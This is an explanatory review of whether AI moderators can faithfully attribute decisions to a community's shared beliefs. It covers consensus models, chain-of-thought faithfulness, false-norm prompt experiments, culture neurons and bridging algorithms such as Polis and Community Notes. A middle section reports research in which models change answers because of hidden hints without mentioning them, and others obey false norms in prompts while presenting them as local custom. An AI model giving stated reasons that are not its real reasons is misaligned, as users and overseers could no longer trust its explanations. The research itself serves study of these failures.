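To test whether a belief caused a decision, a developer can change the belief, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. If the norm is in the prompt, the developer could replace it with a statement that members enjoy jokes about people's jobs, then show the moderator the same joke. If the moderator still removes the joke, it probably wasn't relying on the norm.

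The test can mislead if the joke also contains a slur. The moderator may then remove it under either norm, even though the belief about jobs would have been enough without the slur. The developer should therefore include comments that break only the norm in question. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so comparing removal rates over many runs is safer. The test is hardest when the belief is spread over a model's parameters, because nobody knows how to change only that belief.

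A consensus model makes the test easy because the group's answer is a number in a formula. Suppose a group's shared answer to "How disrespectful is this joke?" is 0.8 on the stretched scale that iDLC-CCT uses, or .69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dana, a member of the group, has a scale bias of 1.2 and a shift bias of −0.5. Ignoring random error, the model expects her response to be

1.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.46,

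or .61 on the 0–1 scale. The gap between .69 and .61 belongs to Dana and not to the group. On the stretched scale, the parts add up exactly: 0.8 from the consensus, 0.16 from her habit of spreading out her marks and −0.5 from her habit of marking low.

If the rule is to remove jokes whose shared answer is above .5, the moderator removes this one. If the developer changes only the consensus, to −0.8, the shared answer falls to .31 and the moderator keeps the joke. Gürkan and Suchow suggest using the same breakdown to show a group why its members disagree, since they may hold different beliefs or only use the scale differently. This depends on the model separating beliefs from scale use correctly, and it can wrongly classify a habit of using the scale as a separate culture.

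Strictly speaking, the model's estimate of the belief causes the decision. When nobody has rated the joke, an accurate notice would say that members would probably find it disrespectful.

The model's output also doesn't include a reason for the group's answer. The model calculates the answer from an embedding of 300 numbers for a food or a public figure, 512 for a face and 768 for a joke. A developer can list how much each number contributed, but learning that the 212th added 0.03 would not help the person who posted the joke understand the decision. Even if a number had a clear meaning, a large weight on it would not prove that the group cares about what it represents, because many sets of weights can fit the same ratings.

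Tracing the prediction back to the ratings would be more useful. In ridge regression, a developer can rewrite the prediction for a new joke as a weighted sum of the group's ratings of earlier jokes. The notice could then show the earlier jokes that contributed most. This would be good evidence of where the prediction came from, and the person who posted the joke could dispute the comparison. It still wouldn't explain why members disliked the earlier jokes.

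### Whether a model's stated reasons are its reasons

A language model can give a reason in plain English, but it writes that reason by predicting likely text, as it writes everything else. "Members find this disrespectful" is likely text for a moderator's explanation, whatever led to the removal. An explanation is faithful only if it names what produced the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt with a warning to models against giving reasons that do not represent their true reasoning and against leaving out causally important factors.

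Most of the research concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a common experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that suggests one of the options, and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews this work, models frequently did so in experiments published in 2023 and 2025. Similarly, if an AI moderator's prompt included the fact that a comment had received twelve complaints, the complaints might change the decision while the notice mentioned only the forum's norms.

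Other 2025 work in the same review is more encouraging. It found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This makes sense for a long calculation, where the model has to write down intermediate results. But a moderator may not need written reasoning to recognise a rude joke, so the finding is less reassuring about the cases it would handle most often. The review also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

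Researchers use different tests for this, and the tests don't all measure the same thing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. One of its tests alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test that changes the prompt factors the model's reasoning identified as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied.

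The test that alters the prompt is better suited to attributing a decision to a norm. Suppose the moderator writes that it removed the joke because of the norm about jobs. Altering the norm in the prompt shows whether the norm affected the decision, whereas altering the moderator's sentence shows only whether that sentence did. A moderator could pass either test while failing the other.

A correct decision is little evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct. It did find that models tended to be more uncertain the more their answers depended on steps other than those that should have supported them, with correlations from .33 to .80 across datasets and models. If this also holds for moderation, the notices would be least reliable on borderline comments,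 where people have most reason to appeal.

Developers probably can't settle this by choosing a model with a good record of faithfulness on other tasks, either. Earlier work that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews suggests that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so a developer would have to test the moderator's faithfulness on moderation tasks.

### Giving a model a false norm

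*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test with cultural beliefs. The researchers built 9,261 scenarios from a reference work on social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. The documented custom is to open it later. The researchers gave three models the country alone, the country with the true norm, or the country with a false norm, which in this example was that people open presents immediately.

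The models answered in free text. Two AI judges then compared the advice with the documented custom, without seeing which norm the model had received. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the custom.

| What the prompt contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

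The last two rows differ only in the norm, and replacing the true norm with the false one lowered the share by 53 to 77 percentage points. A norm written in the prompt therefore often causes the advice, which supports the proposal on the question of cause.

The results are much worse on the question of origin. When the norm in the prompt was false, 93% to 98% of answers, depending on the model, still presented the advice as the named country's custom. Such an answer depends on the norm but attributes it to people who don't hold it. If a developer's database contained a mistaken norm for r/santamonica, the moderator would probably tell users that the members believed it.

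A false norm in the prompt can override a model's knowledge without erasing it. Arif and colleagues looked at scenarios that a model had answered correctly from the country's name alone. When the prompt contained a false norm, Llama answered only 25.5% of these correctly and Gemma 17.6%. The researchers then left the norm in the prompt but blocked the parts of the network that produce the answer from accessing it, and correct answers rose to 88.9% and 85.7%.

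A developer might check an attribution by asking the moderator model, in a separate conversation, what r/santamonica's members think of jokes about jobs. A correct reply shows that the model has the information, but the model may not have used it when it removed the joke.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the false norm was presented. When the prompt stated it plainly, the models gave answers that fitted the real custom in 18.0%, 15.2% and 48.0% of a smaller set of scenarios. When the prompt attributed the same norm to a guide to local customs, the figures fell to between 5.0% and 7.5%. When the user gave the norm and then expressed doubt, they rose to 43.2%, 59.5% and 91.0%. A norm that software retrieves from a database usually comes with an apparent source, so it may be especially hard for a model to reject.

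Arif and colleagues treat obedience to a false norm as a failure. A forum's members might partly disagree, since they would want the moderator to follow their survey answers even if the model expected something else. Obedience also keeps the decision traceable to the written norm, but somebody has to make sure the norm is right.

Training can make models more sceptical of norms in the prompt. After fine-tuning on examples that corrected false norms, the models' answers fitted the real custom at least 85% of the time when the prompt contained a false norm, even for countries left out of the training. When the norm was true, the share fell by five to seven points, and Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. The training also made the answers depend less on the written norm, which protects users from errors in the database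 but moves part of the decision back into the model's parameters, where community members cannot inspect it.

The three models are fairly small, and larger ones may resist false norms better. The study also treats each country as having one set of customs, although many of its residents may not follow them.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

When the belief is stored in a model's parameters, there is no line of text to replace, so researchers alter the network itself. They often work with neurons, the individual units whose values a network calculates as it processes text. If switching off certain neurons worsens a model's answers about Mexico but not its other answers, those neurons help produce its answers about Mexico.

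In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that respond much more to some cultures than to others. They collected 85.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text from six cultures, each paired with a language such as Danish or Persian. In four models, they selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on particular cultures, then excluded those that were also specific to the associated language. On average, 56.7% of the selected neurons remained.

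Silencing the culture neurons made the models worse at predicting text from the corresponding culture and had little effect on text from other cultures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that were not specific to a language accounted for about 76% of this decline. But predicting text is a loose measure of belief, since a model could become worse at predicting Danish proverbs and still give the same answer about what Danes consider rude.

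Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead used questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to correct answers, and excluded neurons that only helped with the answer format or responded to country names. They then silenced the remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, in six models. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B.

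| Test | Guessing | Before | Culture neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Etiquette | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Predicting answers to a values survey | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

With its culture neurons silenced, the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on everyday knowledge, but only about a quarter on etiquette, which is closer to what a moderator needs. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers used questions about everyday knowledge to choose the neurons. In some models, silencing the neurons also did more harm to other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy on a general common-sense test from 76.7% to 52.0%.

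Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons tied to single countries, but the neurons' effects were not confined to those countries. Silencing the neurons for Mexico harmed answers about Mexico most and tended to harm answers about Spain next. The pattern was less clear for questions about etiquette. The neuron most strongly associated with Iran contributed positively on only 38% of the Iranian questions the researchers examined, so it did not control the model's answers about Iranian culture as a whole.

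Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mostly in the later layers of the network, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result when they applied its method to Gemma, and silencing the neurons that method selected barely changed the model's scores. They suggest that those neurons may respond to typical wording rather than cultural content. A developer who wanted to certify that a decision came from "the culture neurons" would therefore get a different answer from each method.

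Even if the methods agreed, they would be too coarse for most attributions. They can show that a model's answers about Mexico depend on a few thousand neurons, but the notice to the person who posted the joke concerns one belief, and neither study isolates a single belief.

Some researchers work with features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that people can often interpret. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses features to identify a model's cultural defaults and to steer its output towards other cultures. In a pilot study based on 16 questionnaire statements, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) finds features that shift a model's stance between individualism and collectivism, and illustrates the effect with example answers.

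Steering shows that turning up a feature can change a model's answer. To show that the feature caused an answer the model gave without steering, researchers need to turn it off. Arif and colleagues tried both with a feature in Qwen. The feature was active in 89% of the answers that resisted a false norm and 37% of those that did not. Turning it off left the rate of resistance at 46.2%. Turning it on raised the rate to 49.5%, compared with 46.0% for a random feature, a difference that could be due to chance. A dashboard showing that a "respect for local norms" feature was active during a decision could be similarly misleading, because the feature might track the decision without causing it.

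### Tracing a belief to its source

A developer who fits a consensus model to survey answers knows whose answers went into it. A language model has usually learned about a community from an enormous body of text, much of it written by outsiders. Researchers have to search that text to trace a belief to its source, but most leading developers do not publish it.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, an older model whose training data anyone can search. They asked it to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably wearing or eating for dinner. They collected 300 completions for each culture and topic, and extracted the foods or clothes mentioned.

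Li and colleagues then looked for documents from which the model could have learned each association, such as the one between miso soup and Japan. A document counted if it mentioned the food and the culture fairly close together and referred to that culture at least as often as to all others combined. They also counted some documents with more references to other cultures if the food and the culture appeared within a couple of sentences of each other. A culture's score was the number of documents that counted divided by the number that mentioned the food. If one culture's score was far higher than the others, they classified the association as memorised.

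By this standard, 46% of the different foods and 26% of the different clothes were memorised for at least one culture. These figures overstate how traceable the model's answers are, because memorised items made up on average only about 4% of responses about food and under 1% of those about clothing. Most responses named things like chicken or a T-shirt, which the model produced for more than half of the cultures.

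The results varied widely between cultures. About 42% of the responses about Mexican food contained memorised items, but none of those about food from Trinidad did. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised foods (a correlation of .67), and the researchers found no memorised clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. The model also transferred items between cultures. For example, it described Korean neighbours wearing kimonos, which it had memorised for Japan. The method therefore often finds the fewest memorised items for the communities that would benefit most from a traceable source.

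Li and colleagues' method does not show that the documents caused the answers. Showing this would require removing the documents, retraining the model and checking whether it still connected miso soup with Japan, which is expensive even for one belief. People born in eight of the cultures judged which items were emblematic of their culture, and their judgments agreed fairly well with the classification. This is some evidence that the associations are accurate, but not that particular documents produced them.

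More importantly for a claim about origin, the method finds text that mentions a community without checking whether its members wrote it. A document about Japan, for example, may be an American's travel diary. Shared beliefs are also harder to search for than foods. Members of r/santamonica could express their dislike of jokes about jobs in thousands of ways without using the word "disrespectful".

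For now, a developer who wants to say that a belief came from a community has the simpler option of collecting it from members, keeping a record and putting it in the prompt. The experiments with false norms suggest that a model will often follow a norm supplied this way. The developer can then test whether a particular decision depended on the norm by changing the norm and running the model again.

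### Whether users want such explanations, and whether they should trust them

Attributing decisions to norms may suit some users better than others. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, cite psychological studies in which people in the United States tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while people in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to social norms and circumstances. For example, someone might explain why a nurse is helping a patient by mentioning the nurse's kindness or the duties of the job.

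Most explanations from AI systems resemble explaining a person's action by their character, because they cite something inside the system, such as its level of confidence or the inputs it weighted most. An explanation such as "Members of this forum find such jokes disrespectful" instead cites a norm outside the system. Peters and Carman suspect that many people in collectivist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as interdependent, would prefer explanations of this kind.

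One review covered 206 studies, published between 2012 and 2022, that tested AI explanations on people. Nearly half did not report which country or region the participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 70.1% nevertheless drew conclusions about users or people in general. Only seven of the 206 considered explanations that cite things like social rules or context, and none tested whether people respond differently to these than to explanations about the system's inner workings.

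So the preference remains a guess, as Peters and Carman acknowledge. The psychological studies asked people to explain human behaviour, and people may want a different kind of explanation from software. The review ends in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so later studies may have supplied some of the missing evidence.

Gürkan and Suchow expect closer alignment with shared beliefs to increase trust, and there is a little evidence that explanations about norms can increase it. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), about 90 people read a robot's explanations of decisions that involved norms, produced by either the full system or one of two alternative versions. They then rated the statement "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way." Trust differed among the three versions (p = .005), but the difference between the full system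 and one of the alternatives could be due to chance (p = .060). The full system's explanations were clearly easier to understand than those from either alternative. The experiment compared ways of explaining decisions about norms, so it provides little evidence on whether mentioning a norm raises trust at all.

The preprint *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* considers robots that must break one norm to follow another. As its title indicates, a justification can restore trust even among people who disagree with the robot's choice. An AI moderator would often need to restore trust this way, since no decision will please everyone in a forum. Citing norms may also have drawbacks. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats the choice of wording as a trade-off between users' trust and their preferences.

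Higher trust is only a benefit if the system deserves it. People who read that members find a joke disrespectful will probably assume that somebody asked the members and that their view decided the matter, but the notice would read the same if neither were true. When Arif and colleagues' models based an answer on a false norm, the answer nearly always described the advice as a local custom. If answers based on true norms do so about as often, the phrase doesn't help users tell true norms from false ones.

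An experiment on whether trust in a moderator is deserved would need two moderators that write identical notices. Only one would change its decisions when the members' beliefs changed. If participants trusted both equally after reading the notices, their trust would have come from the wording. The experimenters could then tell participants how many members had answered the survey and how often each moderator reversed its decision when the norm was reversed, and see whether they then placed more trust in the moderator that had used the members' beliefs.

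## Agreement within a group, agreement across groups, and pluralism

A removal notice may say that "members" find a joke disrespectful even when the members are divided. "What members agree on" could then mean two things. CCT estimates the answer that people within one group share, and if it finds several groups, it estimates one for each. Bridging methods search for statements that people accept even though they disagree about most other things. Suppose r/santamonica's members are split over whether the city should build more housing. CCT could estimate what each side thinks of a joke about landlords. A bridging method could search for a rule about such jokes that both sides accept.

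### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform for public consultations, best known for its use by Taiwan's government. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes how the software estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

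Take a group of 90 people and a group of 10 who vote on two statements:

| Statement | Support among the 90 | Support among the 10 | Support overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | .095 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | .49 |

X wins a simple vote because nearly everyone in the larger group likes it. Y has a much higher product. In practice, Polis adds one to each group's count of agreements and two to its count of votes, so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme estimate. With this adjustment, Y still wins, with a score of about .46 to X's .16.

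If a developer fitted CCT to all 100 people as a single group, it would return "yes" on X. A version that separated the groups would return "yes" for one group and "no" for the other on X, and "yes" for both on Y. CCT could therefore supply some of what a bridging method needs. But the product also depends on the size of each group's majority, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't include.

The product can also rise when support becomes less even across groups, as *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with groups that make up 70% and 30% of the participants. Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept a statement. If support is 60% in both groups, the product is .36. If everyone in the smaller group accepts the statement but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the product is .43, even though most of the larger group does not accept it. The product is higher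 because the uneven split contains more pairs of supporters from different groups, 900 (30 × 30) compared with 756 (42 × 18). Remesh, a platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group, so the even split scores higher there.

Both scores depend on how participants are divided into groups. If Polis failed to separate the 10 from the 90, X would score .865 and Y .70, so X would win instead. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the results can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Blair and colleagues address this by using many divisions instead of one. For each statement other than X, they split the participants into those who approved of it and those who did not, score X on that split, and average the results. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, missing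 votes affected their scores significantly less than Polis's.

### The scoring behind Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social media site X, lets users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. It does without groups altogether. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, describe a model that predicts each rating as

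μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is each rater's leniency, much like the shift bias in CCT. The last term measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, which the model infers from past ratings. The note's score is iₙ, its appeal beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.

Suppose that μ is .4, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Note A has an iₙ of .1 and a viewpoint value of .5, so the model predicts a rating of 1 from raters at +1 and 0 from raters at −1. Note B has an iₙ of .3 and a viewpoint value of 0, so the model predicts .7 from all raters. If nine raters in ten are at +1, Note A's average is .9 and Note B's is .7. An earlier version of the feature required 84% of ratings to be "helpful" and would have shown only Note A, whereas the newer version ranks Note B higher.

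CCT treats agreement between like-minded people as evidence of a shared belief, whereas Community Notes discounts it because people with the same viewpoint can be expected to like the same notes.

In surveys, people with different political affiliations found the notes chosen this way more helpful than those chosen by the 84% rule. People who saw the selected notes on Twitter (now X) were also significantly less likely to reshare the posts. Because a note can appeal to both sides and still be wrong, Wojcik and colleagues separately tested whether notes improved people's understanding of misleading posts.

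What an AI moderator should aim for depends on whether people have to follow the same rule. Members of r/santamonica do, so a standard that both camps within the subreddit accept is attractive. But r/santamonica and r/RoastMe can each keep their own standard.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values, instead of designing them around one averaged set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

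| Form | What the model does | Response to a joke that 60% of r/santamonica finds disrespectful |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains both views |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a chosen perspective | Gives r/santamonica's answer when asked to represent that forum |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Calls the joke disrespectful 60% of the time |

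Encoding a consensus mainly serves steerable pluralism, because a developer can give the model one forum's answers or another's. It conflicts with distributional pluralism whenever members disagree, since a 60–40 split becomes a single answer. It also conflicts with Overton pluralism because it drops the minority's view, although a model that stores several groups' answers could present them all. Neither conflict arises when nearly all members agree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model should mostly give one answer if the population does.

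*Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies how models follow organisations' decision policies, argues that a steerable model should adopt a policy rather than mimic its results. In one domain, models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how well they followed the decision process.

The distributional form would be a strange guide to moderation. A moderator that removed such jokes at random 60% of the time would reproduce the split in members' opinions, but two people who posted the same joke could get different results. The split is more useful as information, because a moderator given the 60–40 figure can refer the case to a human. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also warn that Overton pluralism can create false balance and that steering towards broadly defined groups can produce stereotypes.

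Their experiments suggest that common training methods reduce distributional pluralism. They compared several models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using a distance that is 0 when the model gives each answer as often as the population does. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from .36 to .52, while the distance between Japanese and American answers was .26. Nearly all the other models also moved away from people's answers, and their answers became less varied. The models are old and few, but Nguyen and colleagues' later finding that many models treat statements as common sense to everybody or nobody is consistent with these results.

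Research has not covered the three forms evenly. Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, lists 38 entries for the 29 works that met its criteria: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and only four Overton. All four Overton entries concerned a population as a whole. None tested whether a model could present the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. A developer would need to know this before asking a moderator to explain both sides of a dispute on r/santamonica. The survey's inclusion criteria were strict, so it may have excluded studies that tested this.

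Wu and Bodhwani also caution that a model may not preserve disagreement even if it follows widely accepted principles. In their example, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The error is only 0.1 by a standard measure, but the prediction leaves out the answer chosen by one person in ten.

### Model rules written from public input

Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them through Polis, an online platform. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.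 The first showed less bias than the second across nine social dimensions, and the two performed about equally well on language and mathematics.

The process kept principles that had broad support across the opinion groups Polis found. The constitution excludes statements that divided the groups, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. This is reasonable for a single set of rules, but the model still has to respond when a user raises one of these subjects, and its response will then depend on something other than the public's principles.

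About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, took part in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Each participant read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each one, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

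The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, guessing would score 50%. It also measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, and OpenAI notes that another model might read them differently.

Researchers and a reasoning model both proposed changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements. The researchers noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. OpenAI made the final decisions, so the exercise resembles a consultation more than a vote. OpenAI looked for preferences shared across all the participants and left disagreements between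 them to future research. In a later statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

Taiwan's former digital minister argues for giving communities more direct control over AI in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The essay describes how Taiwan dealt with AI-generated scam advertisements. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 people chosen to resemble the population discussed the problem in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously passed new laws within months. The essay proposes training local AI assistants in a similar spirit, by rewarding answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. It reports that the scam advertisements had disappeared by 2025, but the former minister helped to build the system and is not an independent source. Agreement is also easier to reach on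 fraud than on most subjects, because almost everyone opposes it.

### Choosing from nearly identical answers

People can express a preference only among the options they see. OpenAI wrote three of its four responses to represent different opinions, but developers more often let a model generate all the options at random. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that options generated this way tend to express similar values.

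The researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, some written to express traditional or secular values and others to emphasise security or self-expression. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same requests. In English, the models' responses nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the range of the models' responses.

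Some of the variation between people must be chance. Each person's scores came from about 14 requests, split between two dimensions. Someone who clicked at random would usually score near the middle, where many people would count as unmatched. The comparison therefore probably overstates how far the models are from people's settled values.

When a model generated four responses to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. This second result doesn't depend on people's scores. A religious user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, for example, might prefer a response that draws on their faith, but if all four options are secular, the data will contain a preference for a secular one. A developer could then mistake the lack of alternatives for agreement among users.

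Zhang and colleagues raised the shares to 60% and 53% by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single step. Models trained on such sets also learned the intended values much better, and a single AI judge preferred them to the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from close to half. The judge had also labelled the training data, so these figures show that the values became learnable but don't measure whether people liked the results.

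The team used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how much people disagree. In 44% of comparisons, people also explained their choice. For r/santamonica, the equivalent would be to show several members the same varied set of possible rules and ask for their reasons, instead of asking them to approve a model's first suggestion.

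### Consensus by talking and consensus by calculation

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), an anthropological critique, questions whether any of these calculations should be called consensus. It argues that Polis has turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that software finds in their votes. Polis doesn't let participants reply to one another. One of its founders has said that more people take part because voting takes less effort than writing, and that removing replies produces a table that machines are good at analysing.

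Connor's main source is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. The association tried Polis once and gave it up. The software had identified "consensus" among statements that seemed unrelated, and he thought the word did not apply. In his view, people reach consensus only through physical discussion. Connor found no other public criticism of this kind, so de la Rive Box's experience may be unusual, but his objection doesn't depend on how many people share it.

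Connor also criticises experiments that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write statements likely to win broad agreement. Small and colleagues ran them for *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, using data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of Claude's statements was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents had agreed on much more specific things. They voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road. Claude's statements left out the residents' complaints about developers and possible conflicts of interest.

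This comparison is a stronger argument against letting a model write the statements than against counting votes, because the specific statements also came from Polis. Residents never voted on Claude's versions, and a newer model with access to the original comments might do better. Still, the example shows that bridging scores can favour platitudes over useful compromises. A platitude that 95% of each group accept has a product of .90, far above the .49 for a useful compromise that 70% of each group accept. "Be respectful" would probably score very well on r/santamonica, but a moderator couldn't use it to decide which jokes to remove.

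Connor's objection applies to CCT even more directly. Connor traces Polis's approach to Condorcet's work on juries, which is also one of CCT's sources. CCT requires people to answer independently, so it treats discussion during the survey as contamination, whereas for de la Rive Box, discussion is what makes the result a consensus.

A defender of CCT could reply that the two methods have different purposes. Members of a forum may have learned its standards from one another over years, and a survey can measure those standards without another discussion. This reply is persuasive for settled norms, but less so when r/santamonica faces something new, such as AI-generated pictures of local people. Members may have no shared answer yet, and some would change their minds after hearing from the people in the pictures. A survey taken before that discussion would give the moderator members' first reactions,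 which might be quite different from the rule they would have agreed on afterwards.

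## Whether consensus is a good reason to act

Suppose that r/santamonica's members have now discussed AI-generated pictures of local people, and an accurate survey finds that 90% of them consider the pictures unacceptable. The AI moderator still needs a reason to remove the pictures. The proposal's last premise is that a system that serves a community has some reason to act on the beliefs its members share.

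Under this premise, a consensus gives the moderator only some reason to act. Something weightier can override it, just as caring for a sick child can outweigh a promise to meet a friend. The shared belief need not be true, but the agreement itself must count for something. This is hard to establish because agreement often comes with other things that matter, such as the consent of the people who invite insults on r/RoastMe.

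### The case for following a community's beliefs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, preferences and interests, and favours values. Shared ideals about what is good or bad help communities keep relationships stable and solve problems that need everyone's cooperation. Gabriel therefore thinks it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, even if there are no moral facts.

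Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) develop a similar idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They describe a group's sense of what is appropriate as a tool for preventing and resolving conflict, even when members want different things. This sense varies between groups. For example, moderation that suits a comedy forum may not suit a company's technical support forum. They argue that an AI system designed to please every audience with one standard would end up pleasing none, so they want communities to be able to customise their own systems, which is close to what Gürkan and Suchow propose.

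The argument from coordination is most convincing when having a common rule matters more than which rule it is. If r/santamonica's members expect lost-pet notices to go in a weekly thread, the moderator should put them there, even though separate posts might have worked just as well. The argument is less convincing when the content of the rule matters a lot to somebody.

Respect for self-government is another reason to follow a consensus. Gabriel notes that majority voting lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, treats them as equals, and can give a decision legitimacy that a good argument alone would not. But a survey isn't a vote, because someone who rates a joke 8 out of 10 for disrespect has not said that the moderator should remove it. A developer could largely fix this by asking members to vote on whether the survey should set the forum's standard.

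The last argument starts from the lack of an agreed moral theory. Gabriel points out that every major theory in Western philosophy either has implications that most people find hard to accept or leaves many moral questions undecided. Even if somebody found the true theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different outlooks can accept as fair.

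This is a good argument against letting developers impose their own moral theory, but it doesn't show that a local majority may impose its beliefs on everyone else in the community. Gabriel is looking for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principle for their own reasons. Gabriel argues that a single society's consensus is not enough because oppressive practices can have wide support, decent groups can still conflict, and AI systems often operate across borders.

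Leibo and colleagues are more doubtful that a shared core of morality exists, and think that anything everyone could accept would be too thin to be much use. They put more trust in laws, courts and other ways of settling disputes, and want people who lose a decision to stay engaged in society. They also accept that there is "no neat mapping" from what is appropriate to what is morally good, and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate. Neither work therefore supports the view that a system should do whatever its community agrees on.

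### Agreement about faces

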